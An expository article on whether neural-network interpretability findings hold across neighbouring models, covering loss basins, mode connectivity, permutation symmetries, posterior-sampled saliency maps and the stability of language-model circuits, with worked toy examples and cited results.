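# Do interpretability findings survive in neighbouring models?

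## Loss basins, neighbouring models and what it means for a finding to survive

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which are trained to make the function fit a set of examples. Interpretability findings take several forms. An attribution is a score for how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to an output. A circuit is a small set of components that supposedly carries out one behaviour. In a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, those components are often attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. A feature is a direction or a unit in the network's activations (the intermediate values it computes) that supposedly represents one concept.

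Most circuit findings come from a single network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium, in a network with another random seed or at an earlier point of training. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training with a different seed usually ends at different weights that do the task about as well. A finding survives if it still holds in networks that differ in size, seed or stage of training.

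A finding that does not survive in neighbouring models can still be true of the model it came from. A company that wants to know why its deployed model refused a request needs the mechanism in that model, even if a model trained from another seed would use a different one. But people often state findings more broadly, as facts about how language models do something. As Biderman and colleagues note, anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds has already decided to treat seed-specific detail as noise.

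### The loss as a landscape

The loss L(θ) measures how badly a network fits the data, where θ is the full list of the network's weights. A network with a million weights is a point in a million-dimensional space, and the loss is the height at that point. A loss basin is a region of this space where the loss stays low and doesn't rise markedly along the straight line between any two of its points.

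In large language models, these regions are wide. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) perturbed the weights at random and found that performance stayed nearly identical within a certain region, while capabilities collapsed outside it. Larger models tolerated larger perturbations. Along the worst directions, however, the landscape was consistently sharp.

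To test whether two networks θ₁ and θ₂ share a basin, researchers walk the straight line between them. Each point on the line is a weighted average of the two sets of weights, and the loss barrier is the highest rise along the way, above the loss one would get by interpolating between the two ends:

$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\alpha L(\theta_1)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big]$$

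In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) instead subtract the average of the two end points, which gives the same result when both networks are equally good. They measure classification error at 30 evenly spaced points and count a rise of less than 2% as no barrier. The test is only meaningful for networks that perform well. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) note that the absence of a barrier between two bad networks does not mean that the network in the middle performs well.

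### Two hidden units

It is tempting to read a high barrier as a sign that two networks work differently. A network with two hidden units is enough to show why that is wrong. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the network compute

$$f(x)=v_1\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x)+v_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_2x).$$

A network of two ReLU units with input weights w = (1, −1) and output weights v = (1, −1) computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x. If the task is to return x on the inputs 1 and −1, the mean squared error loss is 0. Unit 1 is active only when the input is positive.

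Swapping the units gives w = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1). The sum has the same two terms in the other order, so the function is still x for every input. But all four weights average to zero across the two settings, so the midpoint network outputs 0 for every input, and the squared error on both examples rises from 0 to 1. Along the line between the two settings, the network computes (2α − 1)²x. The loss is therefore 16α²(1 − α)², which rises smoothly to a peak at the midpoint, giving a barrier of 1 between two copies of the same function.

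The claim "unit 1 detects positive inputs" is true of the original network but false of the swapped one, where unit 1 responds to negative inputs. Relabelling the units makes it true again.

The hidden units in any layer can be reordered without changing the network's output, a property called permutation symmetry. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) describes the reordering with a permutation matrix P. The layer's weights W and biases b become PW and Pb, the next layer's weights W′ become W′Pᵀ, and the two reorderings cancel. The paper calculates that a plain three-layer network with 512 units per layer has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings. The seed alone determines which one a training run ends in.

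Networks with relu units also have a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying both input weights of the original network by 100 and dividing both output weights by 100 leaves the function as x, and unit 1 still detects positive inputs, with no relabelling needed. But the network halfway between the two computes about 25.5x, with a loss of about 600. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the barrier between two solutions can be arbitrarily large in networks with this type of activation before the last layer.

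A curved path avoids the hill, though. If the multiplier rises gradually from 1 to 100 and the output weights are divided to match, the loss stays at 0 throughout. Two trained networks are mode-connected if a low-loss path joins them, and linearly mode-connected if the straight line between them is such a path.

### Four kinds of neighbour

Here, a neighbour is another weight setting with nearly the same loss as the original network. It may lie close to the original or very far from it, and there are four common ways to get one.

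The nearest neighbours come from sampling weights around one trained network. The usual tool is a posterior, a probability distribution over weights that gives more mass to weights that fit the data and agree with a prior, meaning a preference that one states before seeing the data. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, use the form

$$p(\theta)\propto\varphi(\theta)\,\exp\!\big(-n\beta L_n(\theta)\big),$$

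where φ is the prior, n the number of examples and Lₙ the average loss on them. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly the distribution punishes loss, and changing it away from 1 is called tempering. Take 1,000 examples and two weight settings that the prior treats alike, one of them worse by 0.01 in average loss. At β = 1 the better one is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times, more probable. At β = 0.1 the ratio is only e, about 2.7, so a sampler will visit both. Conventions differ here. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) the temperature T = 1/β acts on the prior as well as on the fit to the data; a posterior with T below 1 is "cold" and sharper than the standard one, and one with T above 1 is "warm" and softer.

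Sampling the whole posterior of a large network is infeasible, and an interpretability study is about one checkpoint (a saved set of weights). *Structural Inference*, a 2025 study of small language models, therefore uses a prior centred on the trained weights θ*. This prior multiplies the formula by exp(−γ‖θ − θ*‖²/2), which pulls every sample back towards θ*. Each small step of the sampler combines a move towards lower loss, this pull and random noise. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that the existing proofs that such samplers cover the whole distribution rest on assumptions that neural networks probably violate. They tested the samplers on linear networks whose local geometry can be calculated exactly, and found that the samplers capture real local structure in models of up to about 100 million weights. Whether a finding survives depends heavily on the settings, because with a large γ the samples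 hardly differ from the trained network and nearly any finding will survive in them.

Fine-tuned siblings are models made by running the same fine-tuning recipe (brief further training on a narrower task) more than once from the same checkpoint. They share almost all of their training history, and head 5 in one is usually recognisable as head 5 in another.

Mode-connected neighbours are the networks along a low-loss path, including those at its two ends. Curved paths of this kind are common. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues used them to join vision networks trained from different starting weights. A low-loss path alone is little evidence that the networks on it share a mechanism, since they can rely on different cues in the input.

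A retrained network has the same architecture and recipe but starts from scratch with another seed. The loss usually rises to a high barrier along the straight line between two such networks' weights, and it has been an open question how much of that barrier exists only because the networks order their units differently. Ainsworth and colleagues searched for the reordering that brings one network's weights closest to another's. This removed the barrier between two independently trained ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. They argue that loss landscapes often contain nearly a single basin once one accounts for reordering, but they also construct a pair of solutions that no reordering connects, though ordinary training does not produce it. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) finds that earlier experiments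 support only the claim that each pair of networks has some reordering that connects it, and not the stronger claim that one reordering per network connects it to all the others at once. Numbering the units of a hundred retrained networks in one common scheme requires the stronger claim.

Transformers have other symmetries besides reordering. Their layers read from and write to a shared vector, the residual stream. One can rotate this vector throughout the network and adjust the weights that read and write it without changing any output. Within each attention head, one can also multiply one weight matrix by any of a whole family of matrices and cancel the effect in another. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) measured how accounting for such symmetries affects the barriers between independently trained Pythia language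 models. At 160 million parameters, the raw barrier was 6.28. Weight matching, which extends the method from *Git Re-Basin* to transformer symmetries, only reduced it to 6.04. Adjusting rotations and similar transformations of both networks directly to lower the loss along the line between them reduced it to 0.18. At a billion parameters, this approach reduced the barrier from 4.60 to 0.23. The barrier remained significantly higher for a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, OLMo.

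So much of the distance between retrained transformers is a difference in coordinates. This does not show that they have the same circuits, because a search over rotations can make two networks' weights mix well without pairing their components one to one. The function a transformer computes does not fix the coordinates of its residual stream, so a feature direction from one network means nothing in a retrained one until someone aligns the two.

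### When two runs end in one basin

Frankle and colleagues tested how early in training a network's final basin is determined. They trained an image classifier for a set number of steps, made two copies, finished training both with different data orders and random image alterations, and measured the barrier between the results. Copies made at the start of training ended in different basins for every network except the smallest, a digit classifier. For the others, error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Copies made later ended in the same basin. This happened from 2,000 steps, or 3% of training, for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and from about 20% of training for the larger ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photo collection. Later copies had less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result, so for two of the networks they also trained the copies for a full-length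 run after the split, and the barriers did not change.

Forked copies in that design see different data from the fork onwards, so noise keeps entering throughout training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead introduced a single disturbance. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and added a small perturbation to one copy. They then trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness held equal, so any barrier at the end must come from that perturbation.

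At the start of training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.01% of the scale of the initial weights reliably produced a large barrier, and so did changing a single weight. The same perturbations had far less effect 0.5% of the way into training, and after the halfway point only very large ones (10% of the initial scale) produced a barrier. A wider, shallower network with a slower learning-rate warm-up was more stable, but none of the settings tested removed the early sensitivity.

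To test whether relabelling explained these barriers too, Kwok and colleagues applied the weight matching of *Git Re-Basin* to the diverged pairs, and it did not lower the barriers. They concede that a better alignment might exist, which is a fair worry given how badly weight matching did on transformers. Relabelling is less able to explain their other evidence. They compared the networks' internal activations on the same images with a similarity score that ignores reordering and rotation, and pairs with higher barriers also had less similar activations. The runs seem to have arrived at different functions from almost identical starting points.

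Fine-tuning starts from weights that a long training run has already settled, and is generally more stable. But with BERT, an older language model, the checkpoint with the most pre-training gave the largest barriers on two of the five language tasks. Longer pre-training could also make fine-tuning OLMo on school mathematics problems less stable. So we can't assume that two models are in the same loss basin just because they were fine-tuned from the same model.

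Networks that share a basin may still work by different mechanisms. Kwok and colleagues found measurable differences in activations even between networks with no barrier between them, and Adilova and colleagues' review of earlier work reports conflicting results on whether linearly connected networks are functionally alike. The barrier helps classify a neighbouring model, but researchers still have to check separately whether a finding holds in it.

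### What has to match

Before checking, one has to say what would count as the same finding. The two-unit network can serve once more, with one addition. Give each hidden unit a bias, a constant added before the relu, and consider

$$g(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x+10)-\mathrm{relu}(10).$$

On the inputs 1 and −1 this also returns x, with zero loss. But its unit 1 is active on both inputs, and its unit 2 ignores the input and always outputs 10. Nothing in this shifted network separates positive from negative. (Below −10 it stops returning x, which the training data would never reveal.) Five claims about the original network fare differently in the two variants:

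| What must match | Claim about the original network | Units swapped | Units shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same component | Unit 1 is active only for positive inputs | Fails | Fails |
| The same role, anywhere | Some unit is active only for positive inputs | Holds | Fails |
| The same algorithm | The network splits inputs by sign and recombines the halves | Holds | Fails |
| The same subspace | The value of x lies along the line through (1, −1) in activation space | Holds, with the sign reversed | Holds |
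| The same effect under intervention | Setting one unit to zero removes the answer for positive inputs and spares negative ones | Holds | Fails |

Here the claim about the algorithm fails but the claim about the subspace survives, because the subspace claim concerns only where a quantity is represented, not how the network computes it. The reverse can happen in other networks. Two transformers may run the same algorithm in residual streams that differ by a rotation, so a claim about the algorithm would hold in both but a claim about the raw subspace would not.

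Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which components in two language models may correspond. Functional correspondence means that the components do the same job, wherever they are in the model. Positional correspondence means that they share a position, either absolute (layer 3) or relative (halfway up). Developmental correspondence means that they appear at a similar point in training, relational correspondence that they connect to other components in similar ways, and configurational correspondence that they occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space. Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimal standard. He also points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary in a standard transformer, so there is no reason to expect "layer 3, head 1" to generalise across models.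 He applies the scheme to attention heads in retrained Pythia models.

The table omits the developmental axis, which requires a record of training and cannot be assessed from two finished networks alone. The table's last row is not a separate axis in Trott's scheme, where it would presumably fall under function. It is listed separately here because observation and intervention can give different results. A head may attend to the right word in every network but affect the output in only some of them. Trott accepts that, for his own data, attention patterns are necessary but not sufficient to establish a head's function.

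Whether two networks use the same algorithm is the hardest of these to test, because it seems to require a full description of both algorithms first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid needing those descriptions. They make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, then test whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is near 1 if the comparison cannot tell the two networks apart, and 0 if it always can. They tried this on transformers they had built to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, using six known algorithms with 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms that sort the list first averaged 0.43 with one another, against 0.01 with the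 two that look for duplicates by counting. These results are encouraging, but they come from a toy task. In an ordinary language model, researchers would first have to find out which components play no part in the behaviour, and any mistake in that step would affect the score.

### Noise in the measurement

Circuit discovery can find different circuits in the same model when the prompts are resampled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, without changing the weights. For each task, they resampled the prompts at random 100 times and extracted a circuit from each sample. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across models and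 tasks. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.799.

The analyst's own choices could change the circuit more. On one task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how the method combined scores across prompts and how it replaced activations produced a circuit that had an overlap of 0.086 with a reference circuit. Part of this variation comes from the fast approximations that most studies use. But even when Méloux and colleagues computed the effect of each connection exactly, it varied from prompt to prompt by around half its average size.

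All of this is measurement noise, meaning that the finding varies while the network stays the same, and it can be mistaken for a difference between networks. Suppose circuits from two seeds overlap at 0.55. If rerunning the method on either network alone gives an overlap of 0.56, the comparison shows no difference between the networks. Researchers can check for this by rerunning the method within each network and comparing the overlap between networks with the overlap within them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it reaches an average of 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

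More prompts will not always single out one circuit, because several different circuits may explain a network's behaviour equally well even with unlimited data. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability. They distinguish it from the instability they measured, which is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. When circuits are non-identifiable, two seeds can yield different circuits even though each network contains both.

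## Saliency maps from weights sampled around one classifier

The least demanding test of a finding is to change the network's weights slightly and recompute the finding. Researchers have often done this with saliency maps, which give an attribution to each pixel of an image or each moment of a signal. They can compare two networks' maps directly, without first matching the hidden units, because both maps cover the same pixels or moments and reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its map.

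There are many ways to compute a saliency map. Gradient methods use the slope of the output with respect to each input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output's value back through the layers, dividing it among the units until it reaches the input. Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how far the output drops.

### From one map to a distribution of maps

With fixed weights W and an input x, a deterministic attribution method returns a single map, R_W(x). In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025) treat the weights as random. If W follows a posterior, the map also follows a distribution, which they call the explanation distribution. They draw many sets of weights from an approximate posterior and compute one map of x for each set. They found that 100 samples gave stable results.

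They then summarise the maps, most simply by taking the mean at each pixel. Percentiles show how widely the samples agree. A pixel that is positive in the 5th-percentile map is positive in 95% of the sampled maps. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), Bykov and colleagues call the 5th-percentile map the Intersection and the 95th-percentile map the Union, because a pixel can score highly in the latter even if only a few samples rely on it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues applied a stricter version to networks that model ocean dynamics, placing more trust in a point whose relevance had the same sign in every sampled network. A third method is to cluster similar maps and average each cluster.

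The mean has a mathematical justification. For an attribution method T that is linear in the network's output,

$$T\big[\mathbb{E}_W f_W\big](x)=\mathbb{E}_W\big[T[f_W](x)\big].$$

The mean of the maps is the map of the averaged network, because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. Bykov and colleagues prove this at almost every input for plain gradients, for integrated gradients (which average the slope along a path from a blank input) and for the simplest form of LRP. Their main experiments use other variants of LRP, which the proof does not cover. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this equality generally fails for nonlinear methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input.

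### Two inputs that are always equal

A linear model shows how much attributions can vary while predictions stay fixed. Let the model compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, let the two inputs be equal in every example, and let the target be their common value. The data then fix w₁ + w₂ = 1 but leave the difference d = w₁ − w₂ free, so

$$w_1=\frac{1+d}{2},\qquad w_2=\frac{1-d}{2}.$$

Suppose the prior on d is the normal distribution N(0,1). The data don't constrain d, so its posterior is also N(0,1). All the sampled models make the same predictions whenever x₁ = x₂. They lie on a straight line of zero loss, in a single basin.

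At x₁ = x₂ = 1, multiplying each input by its slope gives the attributions w₁ and w₂. w₁ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It is negative when d is below −1, so the claim "input 1 counts in favour of the output" fails in about 16% of sampled models. The attributions are exact, so this variation is not measurement noise. However, the claim "the two inputs together contribute 1" holds in every model.

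The 16% depends entirely on the prior. If d had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, w₁ would be negative in 2.3% of samples.

In this example, the 5th-percentile map gives both inputs about −0.32, and the 95th-percentile map gives both about 1.32. No sampled model has either map, because each model's attributions add up to 1. If a third input had a weight of 0 in every model, the 5th-percentile map would rank it above the two inputs that produce the whole prediction.

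### Which networks each approximation reaches

The choice of approximation decides which neighbours one looks at.

The Laplace approximation treats the loss around the trained weights θ* as a quadratic bowl. It computes the curvature H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (including the prior's penalty on the weights), and samples weights from the Gaussian N(θ*, H⁻¹). The samples all lie around this one solution and spread farther in directions where the loss is flatter. H has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it too large to store, so researchers simplify it. The simplification that needs the least computation keeps only the diagonal, which ignores how a change in one weight can offset a change in another.

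SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) saves the weights repeatedly late in training and fits a Gaussian to these snapshots. The Gaussian covers the part of the basin that the training run passed through. Because SWAG needs the snapshots, it can't be used when only the final model is available.

Dropout switches off random units at each training step. Leaving it on after training produces a different network on every run, and researchers treat these networks as samples. How much the samples vary depends on the dropout rate and where the dropout layers are, not on how tightly the data constrain each weight.

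A deep ensemble consists of retrained networks, so it can reach several basins, but each member costs a whole training run.

The equal-inputs model illustrates the differences. Suppose its trained weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the data constrain their sum to within a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Approximation | Networks it reaches | Standard deviation of w₁ | Share with w₁ below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
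| Laplace, full curvature | Around one solution, including flat directions | 0.5 | 16% |
| Laplace, diagonal only | Around one solution, without trade-offs between weights | 0.01 | 0% |
| SWAG | Where late training wandered | Close to 0 | 0% |
| Dropout on the inputs | The trained network with parts switched off | 0.5 | 0% |
| Deep ensemble | Wherever separate training runs end | 0.5 | 16% |

Changing w₁ alone spoils the predictions, so the diagonal version treats each weight as tightly constrained and does not capture that the two can move in opposite directions. SWAG produces almost no variation because the inputs are equal, so every training step changes both weights by the same amount and d stays fixed. For the same reason, each ensemble member keeps the d it started with. The table assumes starting values drawn from N(0,1) and no penalty on large weights. For dropout, it assumes that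 each input is off half the time and that the surviving weights double. Then w₁ is always 0 or 1, but the output is 0, 1 or 2, so many of these samples no longer perform the task.

An attribution can thus look perfectly stable under SWAG but change sign in one in six networks under a full Laplace approximation. Calling these samples a "posterior" is also too generous. Pituk et al. (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?*, found that Laplace, SWAG and other common methods, including the Langevin sampling that researchers use on language models, do not update consistently on new data as Bayesian methods should. When a paper reports agreement across 95% of the posterior, it is safer to read this as agreement across 95% of the samples from one approximation.

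### Digits, tumours and watermarks

Bykov and colleagues tested their summaries on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, where only the digit is useful. They used a small image classifier, LeNet, with three approximations: an ensemble of 100 networks, a Laplace approximation that keeps some correlations between weights, and dropout. They computed 100 LRP maps for each of 10,000 test images.

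They scored the maps by AUC and mass accuracy, listed in that order in each cell below. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen digit pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen background pixel, so 0.5 is chance. The mass accuracy is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the digit.

| Map | Ensemble | Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with the mean weights | Not applicable | 0.54 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.92 |
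| Mean of the maps | 0.50 / 0.94 | 0.50 / 0.85 | 0.51 / 0.91 |
| Intersection (5th percentile) | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.99 |
| Union (95th percentile) | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.87 |

Averaging made little difference to either score. The Intersection was the most precise map for the ensemble and for dropout, with nearly all its positive relevance on the digit. The Union covered the largest part of the digit.

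The Intersection's AUC of 0.16 is far below chance, so digit pixels usually rank below the background. Bykov and colleagues take the low score to mean that the Intersection fails to cover the digit, but the equal-inputs model suggests another explanation. If relevance on the digit is large but changes sign between samples, while relevance on the background stays near zero, the digit will have both the lowest 5th percentiles and the highest 95th percentiles. The Union's good score may therefore partly reflect differences between the sampled networks in the sign of the digit pixels' relevance.

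The Intersection's mass accuracy under Laplace is also odd, with a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.41, which is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean. Most images must therefore have scored close to 1 and about a fifth close to 0, perhaps because hardly any pixels were positive in 95 of the 100 maps.

On lung-tissue images, the AUC of the maps against cancer cells marked by pathologists was 0.65 for the single network, 0.66 for the mean map, 0.61 for the 5th percentile and 0.72 for the 99th. The gains are modest compared with the variation between images (standard deviation about 0.17). Still, a pathologist worried about missing a small tumour might reasonably prefer the 99th-percentile map because it is more inclusive.

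The finding that survives most clearly is that some classifiers rely on watermarks. Earlier work had shown that classifiers recognise horses in the Pascal VOC 2007 photo collection partly by a photographer's watermark, and cartons and monitors in ImageNet partly by Chinese-language watermarks. Bykov and colleagues found the watermarks prominent in the 5th-percentile maps, so at least 95% of the samples relied on them. This reliance is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one exact weight setting. But in each case the samples were variants of one trained network, so the result doesn't show whether a network trained from another seed would use the watermark too.

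### Three networks, one voltage signal

*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) applies the method to a classifier of disturbances in mains electricity, such as sags (brief drops in voltage), swells (brief rises) and flicker (a slow fluctuation). The network reads ten cycles of a voltage signal and classifies it as normal or as one of 15 kinds of disturbance. To make the saliency map, the researchers replaced one cycle at a time with zeros and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell.

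They drew three networks from a Laplace approximation and gave them a signal that contained both flicker and a sag. All three classified it correctly, with similar confidence. But their saliency maps differed on whether the classification depended on the sag, the flicker or both.

The sampled networks are very close neighbours of the original. They averaged 98.16% accuracy, against its 98.20%, and were drawn using the diagonal approximation, with a prior that keeps the standard deviation of every weight below about 0.003. The researchers set the spread of the samples by tuning the prior and a multiplier on the curvature until accuracy and confidence roughly matched the original's. How often the maps disagree depends on that tuning, just as the 16% depended on the prior.

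To check whether the percentile maps were any better, they measured how much of the relevance fell inside the true disturbance. For the original network's map, the share was 0.671. For the 5th-percentile map, it was 0.691, a small but statistically clear gain. The benefit varied with the kind of fault:

| Disturbance | Original map | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sag | 0.580 | 0.643 | 0.581 |
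| Swell | 0.449 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| Oscillatory transient | 0.639 | 0.727 | 0.627 |
| Interruption | 0.340 | 0.324 | 0.171 |

The poor result for interruptions comes from the attribution method. During an interruption the voltage is already near zero, so replacing it with zeros barely changes the input. The interruption therefore gets a weak score in the map from every sampled network, and no way of combining the maps fixes this.

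A more general problem with scoring maps by location is that an accurate map will score badly if the network relies on some other part of the signal. Maps score well for matching the physics, and those need not be the maps that best describe the network.

The same percentile method did worse with dropout and with an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble's mean map put 0.625 of its relevance inside the disturbance. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi suggest that Laplace samples rely mostly on the same evidence, so combining them removes individual quirks, while ensemble members rely on different parts of the signal, so combining them blurs the map. This explanation is plausible but far from settled. With a smaller classifier, Chen, Yu and colleagues found that the ensemble's mean map overlapped best with the true disturbance, at 0.671 against 0.651 for a single network, but the share of relevance inside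 the disturbance fell slightly, from 0.613 to 0.601.

The spread of the maps can help show when a signal differs from ordinary test signals. The average gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles was 0.200 on field recordings from a Spanish power network, against 0.111 on ordinary test signals. This gap separated the two groups better than predictive uncertainty did, because the classifier stayed confident on the field data. For signals with a shifted mains frequency, the gap was close to useless and predictive uncertainty worked better.

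### Two sources of error

A summary computed from sampled maps can be wrong because there are too few samples or because they come from the wrong distribution. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi separate the two. Let Pₓ be the distribution of maps for input x under the exact posterior, and Qₓ the distribution under the approximation. Let g be any single-number summary of a map that never changes by more than the map itself does. Write m for the mean of g under Pₓ, and e for the estimate of it, the mean of g over S maps sampled from Qₓ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

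$$|e-m|\le B+D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2S}}.$$

The last term is the sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. D is the largest possible distance between two maps. B is the bias of the approximation, the average distance one would have to move the maps in Qₓ to turn Qₓ into Pₓ. Taking more samples doesn't reduce B, which is about 0.56 for the diagonal Laplace approximation in the equal-inputs model.

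The guarantee is loose in practice. The relevance of a single moment lies between −1 and 1, so with 100 samples and 95% confidence, the sampling term for its mean is 0.27. Actual sampling error seems to be much smaller, since increasing the number of samples from 10 to 200 changed the 5th-percentile map's score by less than 0.005. The size of the bias is unknown, because measuring it would require the exact posterior. The bound also does not apply directly to percentiles, which Chen, Yu and colleagues say need a separate analysis.

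The percentile maps have their own guarantee, which holds only for networks sampled from the same approximation. If 100 such networks each give a value for one moment of the signal, the value from another falls between the 5th and 95th smallest with a probability of about 0.89. A retrained network's value could fall outside this range far more often.

Some attribution methods add measurement noise to all this. LIME, for example, perturbs the input at random, so it gives different maps for the same network. Chen, Yu and colleagues split the total variance at each point accordingly:

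$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\theta]\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid\theta)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the variation between networks, and the second is the noise within each one. The paper's LIME experiments used only one run per network, so the spread of those maps mixes the two. Occlusion has no random step, so its maps vary only between networks.

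### Explaining why an ensemble disagrees

Besides measuring how much the maps vary, one can ask which inputs make the predictions vary. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) divides the variance of an ensemble's predictions among pairs of inputs. The contribution of inputs i and j is the covariance of their attributions across the ensemble. If each network's attributions add up to its prediction, the entries of the full covariance matrix add up to the variance of the predictions.

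In the equal-inputs model, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.25\\-0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its entries add up to 0 because all the models make the same prediction. The negative entries show that whenever one input gains relevance, the other loses it.

A matrix with an entry for every pair of pixels is hard to read, so Bley and colleagues offer two shorter summaries. Keeping only the diagonal gives each input 0.25, while adding up each column gives each input 0. The diagonal correctly shows that the attributions are unstable, but it is not evidence that either input makes the prediction uncertain.

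*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) uses the diagonal to explain predictive uncertainty. The paper notes that the variance of the explanations can be used to explain the variance of the predictions only if the attribution method is linear and its scores add up to the prediction. The equal-inputs model meets both conditions, but its diagonal is still misleading without the negative off-diagonal entries.

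### What an average can hide

Some researchers define the explanation of a Bayesian network as the mean saliency map, as in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021). For linear methods, this map correctly explains the averaged network. It may still describe the individual networks poorly.

Three populations of the equal-inputs model have the same mean map, (0.5, 0.5). In the first, every network has weights (0.5, 0.5), so the mean map describes all of them. In the second, each network relies on a single input, half with weights (1, 0) and half with (0, 1), so the mean map describes none of them. The third is the original population, with d drawn from N(0,1). The covariance matrix distinguishes the first population from the other two, but it is identical for the second and third.

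Clustering recovers the two groups where they exist, but an algorithm set to find two clusters will also find them in the normally distributed population. It would split that population at d = 0 and produce one group with an average map of (0.90, 0.10) and another with (0.10, 0.90). These look like two strategies, although the networks vary continuously from one to the other.

Bykov and colleagues sorted the maps of one picture of trousers, from a small classifier with dropout, into seven clusters. In the 2021 version of their paper, they presented these as the main modes of the network's behaviour, each showing one pattern of decision-making. In the published version, they kept some of that language but added that the clusters need not correspond to separate modes of the posterior. That caution seems right, because Chen, Yu and Muttaqi split 500 maps of one signal into five clusters even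 though all the networks came from a single Gaussian, which has only one mode. The relevance shifted gradually from cluster to cluster, which looks more like a continuum than five separate strategies.

One should check whether individual samples resemble a mean map before trusting it. If they don't, a coarser description of the input may help. For example, the attributions of the two inputs add up to exactly 1 in every network in all three populations. The equivalent for an image would be to report the relevance of a whole region, if the region's total varies less than the relevance of its individual pixels.

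## Language-model circuits when the weights are resampled nearby

A saliency map is easy to recompute in a hundred sampled networks. A circuit takes more work, because researchers find one by ablating components (removing or replacing their outputs) and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. In principle, they can still run the same test by sampling weights near the trained ones, letting the loss rise to a chosen level, and repeating the circuit experiment on the sampled network to see whether the result holds.

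Allowing a higher loss helps separate circuits that lower the loss a lot from those that lower it only slightly. Suppose that two circuits each appear in only one in a million nearby weight settings. One lowers the average loss by 0.05, while the other, which recalls a rare quotation, lowers it by only 0.001. Under the posterior, the odds that a sample contains a circuit are the circuit's share of the nearby settings multiplied by exp(nβΔ), where Δ is the amount by which the circuit lowers the average loss.

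| nβ | General circuit (saves 0.05) | Quotation circuit (saves 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 6,700 | 1 to 900,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1 | 1 to 370,000 |
| 20,000 | Practically certain | 485 to 1 |

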